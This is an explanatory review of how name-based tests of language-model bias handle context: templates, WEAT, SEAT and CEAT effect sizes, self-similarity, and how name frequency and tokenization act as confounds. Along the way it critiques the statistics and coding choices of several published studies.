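# Controlling for context in name-based tests of language-model bias

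## Why the sentence around a name has to be held fixed

Name-based tests of bias measure whether a language model treats some names differently from others. Some tests use people's names as cues to the bearer's sex, race or nationality, while others use the names of countries or celebrities. The researcher chooses a measure, such as how toxic a model rates a comment that mentions the name, and compares the scores for many names.

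Different names occur in different sentences. News reports mention some countries mostly in connection with war and others mostly in connection with football. If a researcher collects ordinary sentences for each name, a gap in the scores may come from the names or from their context, the sentences around them. Context is then a confound, a factor that varies along with the one under study and could produce the same result. One remedy is to put every name into the same sentences. This rules out differences in context as an explanation of the gap but leaves other explanations, and knowing what a model does with a name helps to identify them.

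### How a model represents a name

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, the model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, usually keeping common English words whole and often splitting rarer ones. *Richer Countries and Richer Representations* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) gives the example of "Andorra", which is split into "And" and "orra" by the tokenizer of BERT, a 2018 Google model used in many of the earlier name experiments. The number of tokens in a name is its token length. Rare names tend to have more tokens than common ones, so token length can itself be a confound.

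The model represents each token by an embedding, which is a list of numbers, or vector. Older systems such as word2vec stored one vector per word and used it in every sentence. BERT also starts with one stored vector per token, but then recomputes it in a series of layers that each mix in information from the other tokens in the sentence. BERT learns by filling in hidden words, so it uses the words on both sides of a gap. The result is called a contextual embedding, and it differs for "mouse" between a sentence about computers and one about small animals. The original version of BERT has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. Jurafsky and Martin explain that researchers often average the vectors from the last four layers and treat the result as the word's embedding in that sentence.

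To compare two embeddings, researchers usually compute their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. They multiply the two lists number by number, add up the products and divide by the lengths of both vectors:

cos(v, w) = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + vₙwₙ) / (|v| · |w|)

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with three-number vectors that count how often "pie", "data" and "computer" occur near a word in Wikipedia. "Cherry" has the counts 442, 8 and 2; "digital" has 5, 1683 and 1670; "information" has 5, 3982 and 3325. The cosine is 0.996 between "digital" and "information" and 0.018 between "cherry" and "information".

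The contextual embeddings in BERT's last layer tend to point in roughly the same direction, so even two words picked at random can have a cosine close to 1. A cosine of 0.7 between two country names therefore means little without the cosines of other pairs for comparison. Jurafsky and Martin add that cosine tends to be lower for very frequent words than human judgments of their similarity would suggest. So name frequency, the number of times a name occurs in the model's training text, can affect how accurately cosine measures similarity as well as the similarity itself.

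Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, examined BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. In every layer, a single fixed vector per word accounted on average for less than 5% of the variation among that word's contextual embeddings. Two embeddings of the same word were still closer together than embeddings of two different words. But if one name's vectors vary this much from sentence to sentence, a researcher who takes one name from war reports and another from travel writing will find a difference even if the model handles the two names the same way.

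### Two averages

Write s(n, c) for the score of name n in context c. The score could be a toxicity rating, a cosine with some other word, or anything else that yields a number. Write P(c | n) for the share of the name's sentences that are of kind c. A researcher who averages over natural text then computes

natural average of n = Σ P(c | n) · s(n, c), summed over all contexts c.

In this formula, the name affects both s(n, c), which the researcher wants to study, and P(c | n), which describes what people write about when they use that name and does not depend on the model.

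Suppose two names, A and B, occur only in sentences about sports or war. A higher score is better.

| Context | Share of A's sentences | Share of B's sentences | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 80% | 20% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| War | 20% | 80% | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The model gives the two names the same score in any given sentence. Yet the natural average is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52 for A and 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.28 for B. The gap of 0.24 comes entirely from how often each name appears in each kind of sentence.

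For some purposes 0.52 and 0.28 are the right numbers. If a company uses the model to rank news articles, articles about B will on average rank lower, and B's government may reasonably complain. But the numbers don't show that the model responds differently to the name itself.

In *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) found that BERT's embeddings of North American country names were more spread out than those of African ones. They noted that some names might appear in more diverse contexts, and this contextual diversity would by itself scatter a name's embeddings more widely.

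### The same sentences for every name

A template is a sentence with an empty slot into which the researcher puts one name after another. With a set of templates, the shares P(c | n), which differ from name to name, give way to a single set of shares Q(c):

fixed-context average of n = Σ Q(c) · s(n, c), summed over all contexts c.

In the toy case, A and B now have equal averages whatever Q is. If half the templates are about sports and half are about war, both average 0.4, and the gap of 0.24 disappears. Any gap that remains between two names in identical contexts is a difference in how the model handles the names. When the score comes from embeddings, it is a difference in how the names are represented.

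The design comes from research on hiring. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan built on British correspondence tests that go back to 1970. They answered more than 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 invented résumés, giving each a distinctively White or African-American name at random. Applicants with White names needed about 10 résumés to get one callback, and those with African-American names needed about 15. Because the names were assigned at random, the rest of the résumé could not explain the gap.

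Some language-model researchers write the shared sentences themselves, as Zhou and colleagues did in 2022 with twenty sentences about a country. Others take natural sentences and replace the name, as Wolfe and Caliskan (2021) did in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, using 1,000 sentences about people called Taylor.

Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, also started from natural text, but they avoided names when they looked for it. Their worry was that a search for sentences containing particular names would return sentences skewed towards the cultural associations of those names. So they searched for the pronouns "he" and "she" and their other forms instead. From each of four collections of online comments they drew 1,000 comments with such a pronoun, balanced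 between male and female, and replaced the pronoun with the names of controversial public figures. The score of a name is then

ScoreSens(n) = average over all comments x of [f(xₙ) − f(x)],

where f(x) is the model's rating of the original comment and f(xₙ) its rating once the name has taken the pronoun's place. If one subtracts the ScoreSens of one name from that of another, f(x) cancels. What remains is the fixed-context gap, with each of the 1,000 comments counting equally.

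On Reddit comments, some names raised a toxicity rating, which runs from 0 to 1, by more than 0.03 on average, and others lowered it by almost 0.02. Differences between the sentences cannot explain this, because every name appeared in every sentence.

### The gap depends on the sentences

If B in the earlier example scored 0.1 instead of 0.2 in war sentences, and nothing else changed, the model would now treat A and B differently, but only in war sentences. Three researchers who all held the context fixed and calculated correctly could then measure different gaps: 0 with only sports templates, 0.05 with equal numbers of sports and war templates, and 0.10 with only war templates.

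The gap in natural text is now 0.52 − 0.20 = 0.32. How much of this comes from the model and how much from the sentences depends on how we weight the contexts. The model's different handling of the names contributes 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 if we weight by the contexts in which B occurs, but 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 if we weight by those in which A occurs. Choosing templates also means choosing a weighting, so a researcher who writes twenty sentences off the top of their head has chosen one without knowing which.

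Differences between A and B can also cancel out when scores are averaged across templates. If B scored 0.1 lower than A in war sentences and 0.1 higher in sports sentences, an even mix of the two would give an average gap of zero. A null result from a template test is therefore weaker evidence of no bias if the researcher doesn't also report the scores for each template.

Prabhakaran and colleagues found that the measured effect of changing a name depended on which collection of comments they used, though the difference between collections was modest. For each comment, they took the difference between the highest and lowest toxicity ratings across names, then averaged these differences. The average was 0.103 in comments from a fitness forum and 0.118 in Facebook comments on public figures' posts, with the same names and the same model. For a second model, which rated sentiment from −1 to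 +1, the averages ran from 0.36 to 0.42 across the four collections.

Within a collection, the kind of sentence mattered more. The less toxic a comment was originally, the more a change of name tended to move its rating (the correlation was −0.48). This suggests that a set of mild templates would show larger gaps than a set of hostile ones, but the pattern is loose. The paper's opening example, "I hate" followed by one of four singers' names, is hostile, yet its toxicity rating ran from 0.69 for Rihanna to 0.90 for Justin Timberlake. The sentiment model rated the Rihanna sentence the most negative of the four. The toxicity range of 0.21 across just four names is about twice the average range in real comments, so a single striking template is a poor guide to the average.

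Scores vary more with context on word-association tests, which measure whether a model's embeddings of one group of words are closer than another group's to, say, pleasant words. *Mind Your Bias* (2022), a review of methods for detecting bias, reports one test on which BERT scored 0.68 with the words in template sentences and 0.07 with them in Reddit comments. On another test, scored the same way, it got 0.93 with templates and 0.61 with Reddit comments. Someone who used only the templates would have reported a sizeable bias in both cases.

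Even a sentence with almost no content, such as "This is ___," is a particular context, and a rather unusual one, so using it does not avoid the problem. Researchers call such templates semantically bleached. If they carried no information about gender, they should all give similar measurements of a model's gender bias. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021), a survey of bias measures, tested this and found that they did not, and that the choice of template could change the measured bias significantly. The survey also points out that there is no agreed way to measure how much meaning a template carries for a model, as opposed to a human reader.

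I take the practical upshot to be modest.

A template set should resemble the text people will use the model on. A test of a moderation system for a fitness forum, for example, should use comments from fitness forums. When testers have no single use in mind, Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend a diverse set of sentences, and the spread of results across those sentences matters as much as the average.

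### What the model learned before the test

Templates equalise the test context (the sentence in which the researcher measures a name) but not the training contexts (the sentences in which the name appeared during training). Those training sentences shaped the model's weights, which are used to process every template.

In the altered toy case, B scored 0.1 lower than A in war sentences, perhaps because 80% of the sentences about B in the model's training text were about war. Prabhakaran and colleagues describe how a model may come to associate negativity with a name that often occurs in negative contexts, and then rate new sentences containing that name more negatively. The imbalance that the researcher removed from the test may therefore have caused the difference that the test detects.

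Training can also affect how strongly a name's embedding depends on its sentence. Zhou and colleagues proposed this in 2021, after they put country names into identical sentences and found that the differences persisted. They hypothesized that BERT had learned to encode more information about the context in the embeddings of frequent words. To test this, they put BERT's blank symbol at a random position in each of 30 sentences and trained a simple classifier to identify the sentence from the symbol's embedding. They then put 500 random words in the same positions and used the classifier to identify the sentence from each word's embedding.

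The classifier was right 97% of the time. Its error rate was 4.5% for words with fewer than 1,000 occurrences in the training text and less than 0.07% for words with more than 100,000. So the embedding of a frequent word seems to hold more recoverable information about its sentence, even when every word is placed in the same sentences. The correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of frequency was a moderate 0.36, so other factors could also have a large influence. The test also used words in general and put them in random positions, where many made no sense, so it supports the explanation for country names only indirectly.

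A model can be right to treat two names differently. Prabhakaran and colleagues give the example of comparing someone to Hitler or to Gandhi. A sentiment model should score the two sentences differently, and it can do so only because of what it has learned about the names. It is much harder to think of a good reason for scores to differ between ordinary first names, which is one reason such names suit tests of bias.

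A gap that remains when the sentences are identical can still have several explanations. One name may have appeared in the training data more often than the other, or in more varied or more unpleasant sentences, or the tokenizer may split it into more pieces. These factors tend to go together, since a common name usually appears in more varied sentences and is kept as a single token. Adding more templates will not separate them, because training fixed them all before the test began.

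## Association tests in neutral sentences and in natural ones

The best-known word-association test for embeddings originally used no context. It adapts the Implicit Association Test, a timed test in which people sort words as fast as they can, which the psychologist Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. In one version, 26 people found it easier to pair pleasant words with European American names than with African American names.

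*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) replaced the reaction times of the Implicit Association Test with cosines between word embeddings. Most later association tests for language models derive from its Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT).

### From cosines to an effect size

WEAT needs four lists of words. X and Y are equally long lists of names, for example European American and African American ones. A and B are lists of attributes, such as pleasant words ("love", "peace") and unpleasant words ("murder", "filth"). Each name w gets an association score, which is positive if its embedding is closer on average to the pleasant words:

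s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B.

The effect size d compares the two lists of names:

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all names in X and Y.

Here is an example with invented cosines and two names per list.

| Name | Average cosine with pleasant words | Average cosine with unpleasant words | Association score |
|---|---|---|---|
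| Emily | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Greg | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Lakisha | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Jamal | 0.18 | 0.20 | −0.02 |

The scores for Emily and Greg average 0.08, and those for Lakisha and Jamal average 0. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.052, so d = 0.08 / 0.052 = 1.55. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 a small effect and 0.8 a large one, and d cannot exceed 2.

The statistic d measures the gap between the two lists relative to the spread of their scores. If every score in the table were ten times smaller, d would still be 1.55, so a large d can come from a gap in cosines too small to matter in any application. More scatter within a list also lowers d, even if the gap between the lists stays the same.

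To compute a p-value, the researcher shuffles the names between X and Y many times and counts how often the shuffled lists differ more than the real ones do.

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an early draft of the paper, reports d = 1.41 for the racial name test. The test used GloVe embeddings, which give each word a single vector based on the words that occur near it in web text. The human experiment gave d = 1.17, but the draft warns against comparing the two numbers. WEAT has no participants, so its d and p-value reflect variation between words rather than between people.

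Some of the African American names from the original experiment were too rare in the web text, so Caliskan-Islam and colleagues dropped them, along with an equal number of European American names picked at random. This kept the lists equally long but did not match the remaining names for frequency. The test also could not separate a name from its usual surroundings, because a GloVe vector summarizes those surroundings.

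### Eight bleached sentences

*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which extends WEAT to models that turn a whole sentence into one vector. SEAT puts each name into eight templates, including "This is Adam", "Adam is there" and "The person's name is Adam", and puts the attribute words into similar sentences, such as "This is freedom". It uses WEAT's formula with sentence vectors in place of word vectors.

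May and colleagues meant these templates to be semantically bleached. Words such as "this" and "there" point to something but add little description, so the sentence should mean hardly more than the word in its slot. They wanted to measure what an encoder associates with a name, rather than with the contexts in which that name was common during training.

Bleached words can still affect the result, even with their simplest encoder. It averages the GloVe vectors of the words in a sentence, so the vector for "Adam" is the same in every template. Yet the effect in the racial name test fell from 1.41 for names alone to 0.52 for names in sentences. The likely reason is the denominator of d. "Adam is here" and "The person's name is Adam" have different averages, and this variation makes the two lists overlap more.

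BERT showed almost no racial effect, with effect sizes of −0.11 for names alone and 0.05 in sentences. May and colleagues cautioned against reading this as a lack of bias. They also found a worrying inconsistency between two similar tests. BERT's sentence vectors linked mathematics with men and the arts with women (p = 0.00001), but the same test with science in place of mathematics gave p = 0.14. They suspected that the sentence templates carried more meaning than intended, or that cosine was a poor measure of similarity for such models.

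They also tried a sentence with more content, "___ is an engineer", to test whether BERT associated male names with competence more than female ones. The effect was −0.81 for names alone, 0.39 in bleached sentences and 1.17 in the engineer sentence. Male and female names had identical contexts each time. Only the effect in the engineer sentence was significant at the 0.01 level, and it was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests.

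Sentence tests reached significance more often than word tests, although their effects tended to be smaller. For Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, the racial effect was 0.52 and not significant for names alone, but 0.32 and significant in sentences (before the same correction). Eight templates turn each name into eight items, which the shuffling treats as separate cases. The extra items make a small p-value easier to reach without adding any names.

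*Mind Your Bias*, by Silke Husse and Andreas Spitz, traced the odd results for ELMo, a 2018 model, to a coding error. The program passed each sentence to ELMo as a string of characters instead of the required list of words. In the corrected replication, the racial effect changed from −0.38 to 0.37, and the effect linking male names with careers changed from −0.38 to 1.38.

### The whole sentence or only the name

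Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, kept the bleached templates but measured the contextual embedding of the name rather than a vector for the whole sentence. They argued that the rest of the sentence could obscure the effect of the name. For comparison, they also ran the tests on the name alone and on the whole sentence.

The table gives some of their effect sizes for the base version of BERT and the smallest version of GPT-2. A positive number means the first group of names is closer to the first group of attributes.

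| Names and attributes | Model | Name alone | Whole sentence | Name in sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European/African American, pleasant/unpleasant | BERT | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| European/African American, pleasant/unpleasant | GPT-2 | 1.34 | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Male/female, career/family | BERT | −0.49 | −0.74 | 0.67 |
| Male/female, pleasant/unpleasant | BERT | 0.69 | 0.68 | −0.44 |

On the career test, BERT appears to go against the stereotype when whole sentences are compared, but to follow it when the names in those same sentences are compared. On the pleasantness test for male and female names, the sign changes in the opposite direction, from positive for whole sentences to negative for names.

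Across their tests and six contextual models, Tan and Celis counted 93 cases with a significant effect in the whole sentence, in the name's embedding or in both. The two measures agreed in only 35 of them. In 34 cases only the name's embedding showed the effect, which supports their proposal, but in 24 only the whole sentence did. So the sentence vector does not simply dilute a signal that the name's embedding carries in full. (ELMo is one of the six models, and Tan and Celis had reused the faulty code, so the exact counts are unreliable.)

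They also note that none of the negative effects was significant, but their one-sided test could not have found one that was. It counts only how often shuffled lists give a more positive difference than the real ones, so a strongly negative effect gets a p-value near 1, however unlikely it would be by chance.

### Ten thousand draws from Reddit

Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, did not use templates. They point out that BERT completed "Men excel in ___" with "science" and "Women excel in ___" with "sports", but chose "wit" for both "The man is known for his ___" and the equivalent sentence about a woman. A researcher who chose the second wording would have missed the difference.

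Guo and Caliskan's Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) draws on 500 million Reddit comments written in 2014. For every name and attribute word, the researcher picks a random sentence that contains it and takes the word's embedding in that sentence. The WEAT formula then turns these embeddings into one effect size. Guo and Caliskan repeated this 10,000 times per test to get a distribution of effect sizes. The number of possible combinations is far larger, since even 20 words with two sentences each give 2²⁰, or more than a million.

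To summarise the distribution, they borrowed a method from meta-analysis, the statistics of combining studies. A fixed-effects model assumes that all studies estimate the same true effect and differ only by error. A random-effects model lets the true effect itself vary, here from one set of contexts to another. The pooled effect is a weighted average of the N individual effects dᵢ:

pooled effect = Σ vᵢdᵢ / Σ vᵢ, where vᵢ = 1 / (Vᵢ + σ²).

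Vᵢ is the variance within draw i, and σ² is the variance between draws. To estimate σ², Guo and Caliskan sum the squared distances of the effects from their weighted average, each weighted by 1/Vᵢ. If error within the draws were the only source of variation, this sum would be about N − 1. They rescale any excess to get the estimate of σ².

The weights matter little. Guo and Caliskan set Vᵢ to the square of the denominator of d. This is a variance of differences between cosines, so it is tiny. In the example with Emily and Jamal, it would be 0.0027. If the effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 across draws, σ² is about 0.25, which is much larger than Vᵢ, so all draws get nearly the same weight and the pooled effect is close to a plain average.

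The p-values are more of a problem because they depend on the number of draws, which the researcher chooses. The standard error of the pooled effect is 1/√(Σ vᵢ), which in this example is about 0.5/√10,000 = 0.005. A negligible effect of 0.02 is then four standard errors from zero and highly significant. With 1,000 draws it would be only 1.3 standard errors from zero. Guo and Caliskan found that five results lost their significance when they reduced the draws from 10,000 to 1,000, although no pooled effect changed by as much as 0.1.

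On the racial name test, GPT-2's pooled effect was −0.19 with one sample of Reddit sentences and +0.09 with another, which Guo and Caliskan used for all four of their models. Both p-values were below 10⁻³⁰, so even a p-value this small does not guarantee that the effect will have the same sign in a different sample. BERT's effect on the career test was 0.92 with one sample and 0.41 with the other. Guo and Caliskan describe the differences between the two procedures as small, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

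The distribution itself is more informative. A single template gives one number and doesn't show how it would change in another sentence. CEAT showed that the changes were large. GPT-2's effects varied most from draw to draw, followed by those of GPT, BERT and ELMo, in that order. The models ranked in the reverse order by average effect size.

Guo and Caliskan link this to self-similarity, the average cosine between embeddings of the same word in different sentences, which Ethayarajh had found to be lowest in GPT-2 and highest in ELMo. They suggest that a word whose embedding depends heavily on context carries weaker general stereotypes. But some of the pattern may come from how d is calculated. Suppose each name's score in the earlier example also varies randomly with its sentence, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The gap between the lists is still 0.08 on average, but the overall standard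 deviation rises from 0.052 to 0.072, so d falls from 1.55 to about 1.1. A model with more context-dependent embeddings would then look less biased even if its average treatment of the names were the same.

CEAT also brings back the confound that templates remove. For each name, it uses sentences that Reddit users wrote about people with that name, so the pooled effect reflects both how the model handles names and which topics the users chose. Guo and Caliskan suggest that negative effects arise because some words occur more often in contexts that go against the stereotype.

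### Why templates gave larger effects

In *Mind Your Bias*, Husse and Spitz ran eight association tests, most of them with names, on five models, once with bleached templates and once with Reddit comments. The table gives the average absolute CEAT effect size, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Templates | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 0.71 | 1.03 |
| BERT | 0.72 | 0.38 |
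| GPT-2 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| OPT | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| BLOOM | 0.25 | 0.08 |

These models date from 2018 to 2022, and the versions tested were small. OPT had 125 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and BLOOM had 560 million, whereas GPT-3 already had 175 billion in 2020. Guo and Caliskan wanted to test GPT-3 too, but its interface did not provide embeddings. The results from these models don't show how large a template effect would be in a 2026 model.

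Templates gave larger effects than Reddit comments in every model except ELMo. One possible reason is that Reddit comments add variation unrelated to the names, which inflates the denominator of d. That would also explain at least why ELMo's effects did not shrink, since its embeddings depend least on context.

Random variation can only pull an average effect towards zero, not reverse it. Yet on the racial name test, OPT scored −0.21 with templates and +0.21 with Reddit comments. On a test of stereotypes about African American women, GPT-2 went from −0.53 with templates to +0.48 with Reddit comments. ELMo's effects also grew in natural sentences, from 0.68 to 1.43 on the career test. Perhaps Reddit users mention women's names more often in sentences about families, and ELMo's embeddings reflect some of that, but the comparison cannot confirm this.

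There is also reason to doubt that templates measure bias accurately. *Mind Your Bias* found significant results more often with Reddit comments than with templates, and suggests that natural text makes subtler biases easier to detect. However, the SEAT versions used up to 1,000 comments per word, which also made significance easier to reach. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* found that bias scores from nine bleached templates correlated very weakly with each other, and some correlations were negative. Experiments that reword a template but keep the names test for the same kind of inconsistency.

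*Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) goes further and calls SEAT an ineffective measure for BERT, with erratic results when the templates contain more context. It partly bases this on SEAT showing no significant bias on four of six tests after the researchers had tried to remove gender bias from BERT. This is weak evidence, because a working test would give the same result if the removal had succeeded. The instability under added context is the more serious objection, and it fits the engineer example of May and colleagues.

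When a tokenizer splits a name, the researcher has to pick one piece's embedding or average them all, and this choice can change the sign of the measured effect. Tan and Celis used the first piece. Guo and Caliskan used the last, because GPT-2 reads from left to right and its embedding of the first piece contains no information about the rest of the name. Husse and Spitz tried both. On the racial name test with Reddit comments, the pooled effect for OPT was 0.64 with the first piece and −0.09 with the last, while for BERT it was 0.22 and 0.15. They concluded that the choice made no apparent difference, which fits the BERT results but not the OPT results.

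The artefact and clean-signal explanations are both plausible, and comparing templates with Reddit comments does not show which is right, because two things change at once. The templates are short, odd sentences shared by every name, whereas the Reddit comments are natural and differ from name to name. To separate these two effects, a researcher would have to put all the names into the same natural sentences, as Wolfe and Caliskan did when they computed an association score for each name.

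## First names in 1,000 sentences written about Taylor

Wolfe and Caliskan put 3,757 US first names into the same 1,000 sentences from Reddit and measured how much each name's embedding changed from one sentence to the next. Holding the context fixed let them test whether models represent rare names differently from common ones. They measured bias with association scores from a single bleached template instead, so the paper cannot show whether shared natural sentences give larger or smaller bias effects than templates do.

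Wolfe and Caliskan tested 12-layer versions of BERT, GPT-2, T5 and XLNet, and found that in all four, the embeddings of rare names changed less from sentence to sentence than those of common names. They attributed this to overfitting, but a programming error had produced their main evidence for that explanation.

### Borrowing the sentences

They chose Taylor because it is fairly unisex. US records for 1990 list 7,258 girls and 6,577 boys with the name. In each sentence they replaced Taylor with every other name in turn, so that "I saw Taylor last week" became "I saw Latisha last week".

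A name's embeddings can vary only as much as its sentences do. Bleached templates such as "This is ___" provide little context, whereas Reddit comments cover many subjects. But if every name had kept its own comments, differences between names would again have been confounded with differences in context. Ethayarajh found that words such as "the", "of" and "to" had some of the most variable embeddings, although they have few separate meanings. He concluded that the variety of a word's contexts drives the variation in its embeddings. Common names probably appear in more varied contexts than rare ones.

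The borrowed sentences still reflect the name Taylor. Wolfe and Caliskan removed those containing the full name of a public figure, such as Taylor Swift. But fans often call the singer just Taylor, so a comment about "Taylor's new album" would pass this filter, as would one about Taylor guitars. Sentences like these suit some of the 3,757 names much better than others.

Pronouns could also have affected the results. Wolfe and Caliskan describe replacing only the name, which would turn "Taylor said she was tired" into "James said she was tired". If "she" was more common than "he" in the 1,000 sentences, male names were mismatched with pronouns more often, and this may have made their embeddings vary more. Male names are also more frequent on average in the training text, so the mismatches could account for part of a correlation between frequency and variation. A second set of sentences, such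 as ones about people called Jordan, would have shown how much the results depend on using sentences about Taylor.

### Self-similarity

Ethayarajh's measure of this variation is self-similarity. If w₁ to wₙ are a name's contextual embeddings in n sentences, all from the same layer of the model, then

self-similarity of w = 1/(n² − n) · Σ cos(wᵢ, wⱼ), summed over all i and j with i ≠ j.

Suppose a name has the embeddings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) in three sentences. The cosine is 0.8 for the first and second, 0.6 for the first and third, and 0.96 for the second and third. The sum includes each pair twice, so it is 4.72, and dividing by 9 − 3 = 6 gives a self-similarity of 0.79. If the embedding did not depend on the sentence, all three would be identical and the self-similarity would be 1. With 1,000 sentences, each name has 499,500 pairs.

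Wolfe and Caliskan then correlated self-similarity with name frequency using Spearman's rho, which compares two rankings of the names. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the exact reverse of the other.

They estimated the frequencies from public reconstructions of the training text, because most of the originals were unavailable. For BERT, they used a copy of a collection of free online books and a 2017 snapshot of English Wikipedia. They used the same counts for XLNet, although its developers had also trained it on three other collections.

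| Layer | BERT | GPT-2 | T5 | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.688 | −0.703 | −0.523 | −0.763 |
| Second | −0.683 | −0.681 | −0.574 | −0.732 |
| Semantic | −0.693 | −0.633 | −0.573 | −0.698 |
| Output | −0.598 | −0.640 | −0.573 | −0.649 |

The "semantic" layer is the one whose embeddings best matched human ratings of how pleasant words are. It is layer 9 in BERT and the output layer in T5.

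All sixteen correlations are negative, so the rarer a name was, the more alike its embeddings tended to be, even though every name was placed in the same 1,000 sentences. This fits Zhou and colleagues' proposal that BERT encodes more about the context in the embeddings of frequent words. Their classifier test put words in random positions, whereas the names here mostly appeared where a name makes sense.

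Ethayarajh also subtracts a baseline, the average cosine between random words in the same layer, which Wolfe and Caliskan left out. The baseline is a single number per layer, so subtracting it would not change the order of the names or the value of rho, but it matters for interpreting the raw figures. The average self-similarity of 0.81 for single-token names in GPT-2's output layer is not necessarily high, because Ethayarajh had found that even two random words have a cosine close to 1 there.

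In a later experiment, Jeoung, Diesner and Kilicoglu (2023), in *Examining the Causal Effect of First Names on Language Models*, compared the embeddings of different names with each other, rather than those of one name across sentences. They used the 200 most frequent and 200 least frequent names in US birth records, and a version of GPT-2 that they had trained further on questions about social situations. In the last layer, the embeddings of the rare names were less similar to each other than those of the common names. Jeoung and colleagues concluded that the model contextualized rare names less, which Wolfe and Caliskan had concluded from the higher similarity of a rare name's embeddings across sentences. Both findings can be true, because the embedding of a rare name can stay almost the same in every sentence and still be far from those of other rare names.

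### Whose names are rare

The race labels came from *Demographic aspects of first names* (Tzioumis, 2018), which compiled 4,250 first names from US mortgage applications of 2007 and 2010 on which people had stated their race. Wolfe and Caliskan labeled each name with the race that most of its bearers had stated and the gender with more births under that name in 1990. For each group, the table shows the median number of times a name occurred in Wikipedia and in C4, the web text Google used to train T5, and the share of names that two of the tokenizers kept as a single token.

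| Group | Names | Median in Wikipedia | Median in C4 | Single token in BERT | Single token in GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White male | 1,216 | 28,455 | 163,014 | 61.9% | 53.5% |
| Black male | 32 | 21,857 | 125,743 | 56.3% | 43.8% |
| Asian male | 263 | 10,102 | 66,661 | 33.1% | 37.6% |
| Hispanic male | 243 | 8,384 | 30,760 | 32.9% | 24.3% |
| White female | 1,621 | 5,968 | 41,710 | 30.8% | 21.1% |
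| Asian female | 156 | 5,660 | 32,257 | 21.8% | 25.0% |
| Hispanic female | 189 | 3,372 | 13,149 | 12.2% | 8.5% |
| Black female | 37 | 1,566 | 16,843 | 8.1% | 54.1% |

White male names had the highest median frequency in every collection of text. In Wikipedia, their median was about 18 times that of Black female names. Race alone doesn't explain the gaps, since Black male names were three to four times as frequent as White female names in both columns.

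Some of the paper's general statements go further than its figures support. Wolfe and Caliskan write that every male group had a higher median than every female group in C4, but Hispanic male names were rarer there than White or Asian female names. They also write that White male names were the most likely to be single tokens in every model, but in GPT-2 Black female names were slightly ahead, at 54.1%. That is 20 of 37 names, compared with 3 of the same 37 in BERT and 1 in T5. The 54.1% may be a mistake, because these names had a median of only 1,034 occurrences in the reconstruction of GPT-2's training text, compared with 13,593 for White male names.

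The figures for Black names rest on just 69 names, because first names are a poor guide to who is Black in the United States. When Tzioumis tested his list on 20,000 other mortgage applicants, most of the Black applicants had first names with a Black share below 20% on the list. A name shared by Black and White Americans usually gets the label "White", so only the most distinctive names remain in the Black groups. The source of the list also reduces the number of Black names. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* compared the list with the census and found that the mortgage data over-represent White and Asian people and under-represent Black and Hispanic people.

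The same broad pattern appears in the 5,748 first names that An and Rudinger (2023) took from US voter files for *Nichelle and Nancy*. BERT's tokenizer kept White names and male names whole more often than other names.

### Frequency or token length

The self-similarity result could also be an effect of token length, because in BERT a name's frequency correlated with whether it was a single token (rho = 0.835). The highest possible rho was 0.85, because 40% of BERT's names are single tokens and a yes-or-no variable cannot correlate perfectly with a ranking. So nearly all of BERT's single-token names must be more frequent than nearly all of its split names.

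By the same arithmetic, the difference between single-token and split names alone can produce a correlation no stronger than a rho of −3p(1 − p), where p is the share of single-token names. Rho would reach this limit if every single-token name were more frequent and less self-similar than every split name, and if frequency were unrelated to self-similarity within each group.

| Model | Single-token names | Rho of frequency with being a single token | Strongest rho of frequency with self-similarity | Limit from splitting alone |
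|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 40% | 0.835 | −0.693 | −0.72 |
| GPT-2 | 33% | 0.772 | −0.703 | −0.66 |
| T5 | 19% | 0.630 | −0.574 | −0.47 |
| XLNet | 38% | 0.792 | −0.763 | −0.70 |

In GPT-2, T5 and XLNet, the strongest correlation exceeds the limit, so something besides the difference between whole and split names must contribute. That could be frequency or the number of pieces in a split name. A name in four pieces is probably rarer than a name in two, but Wolfe and Caliskan put both in the same category. In BERT, splitting could account for nearly all of the correlation, but only if it divided the names almost perfectly by self-similarity. Wolfe and Caliskan did not report the correlation among single-token names alone, which would have held the number of pieces constant.

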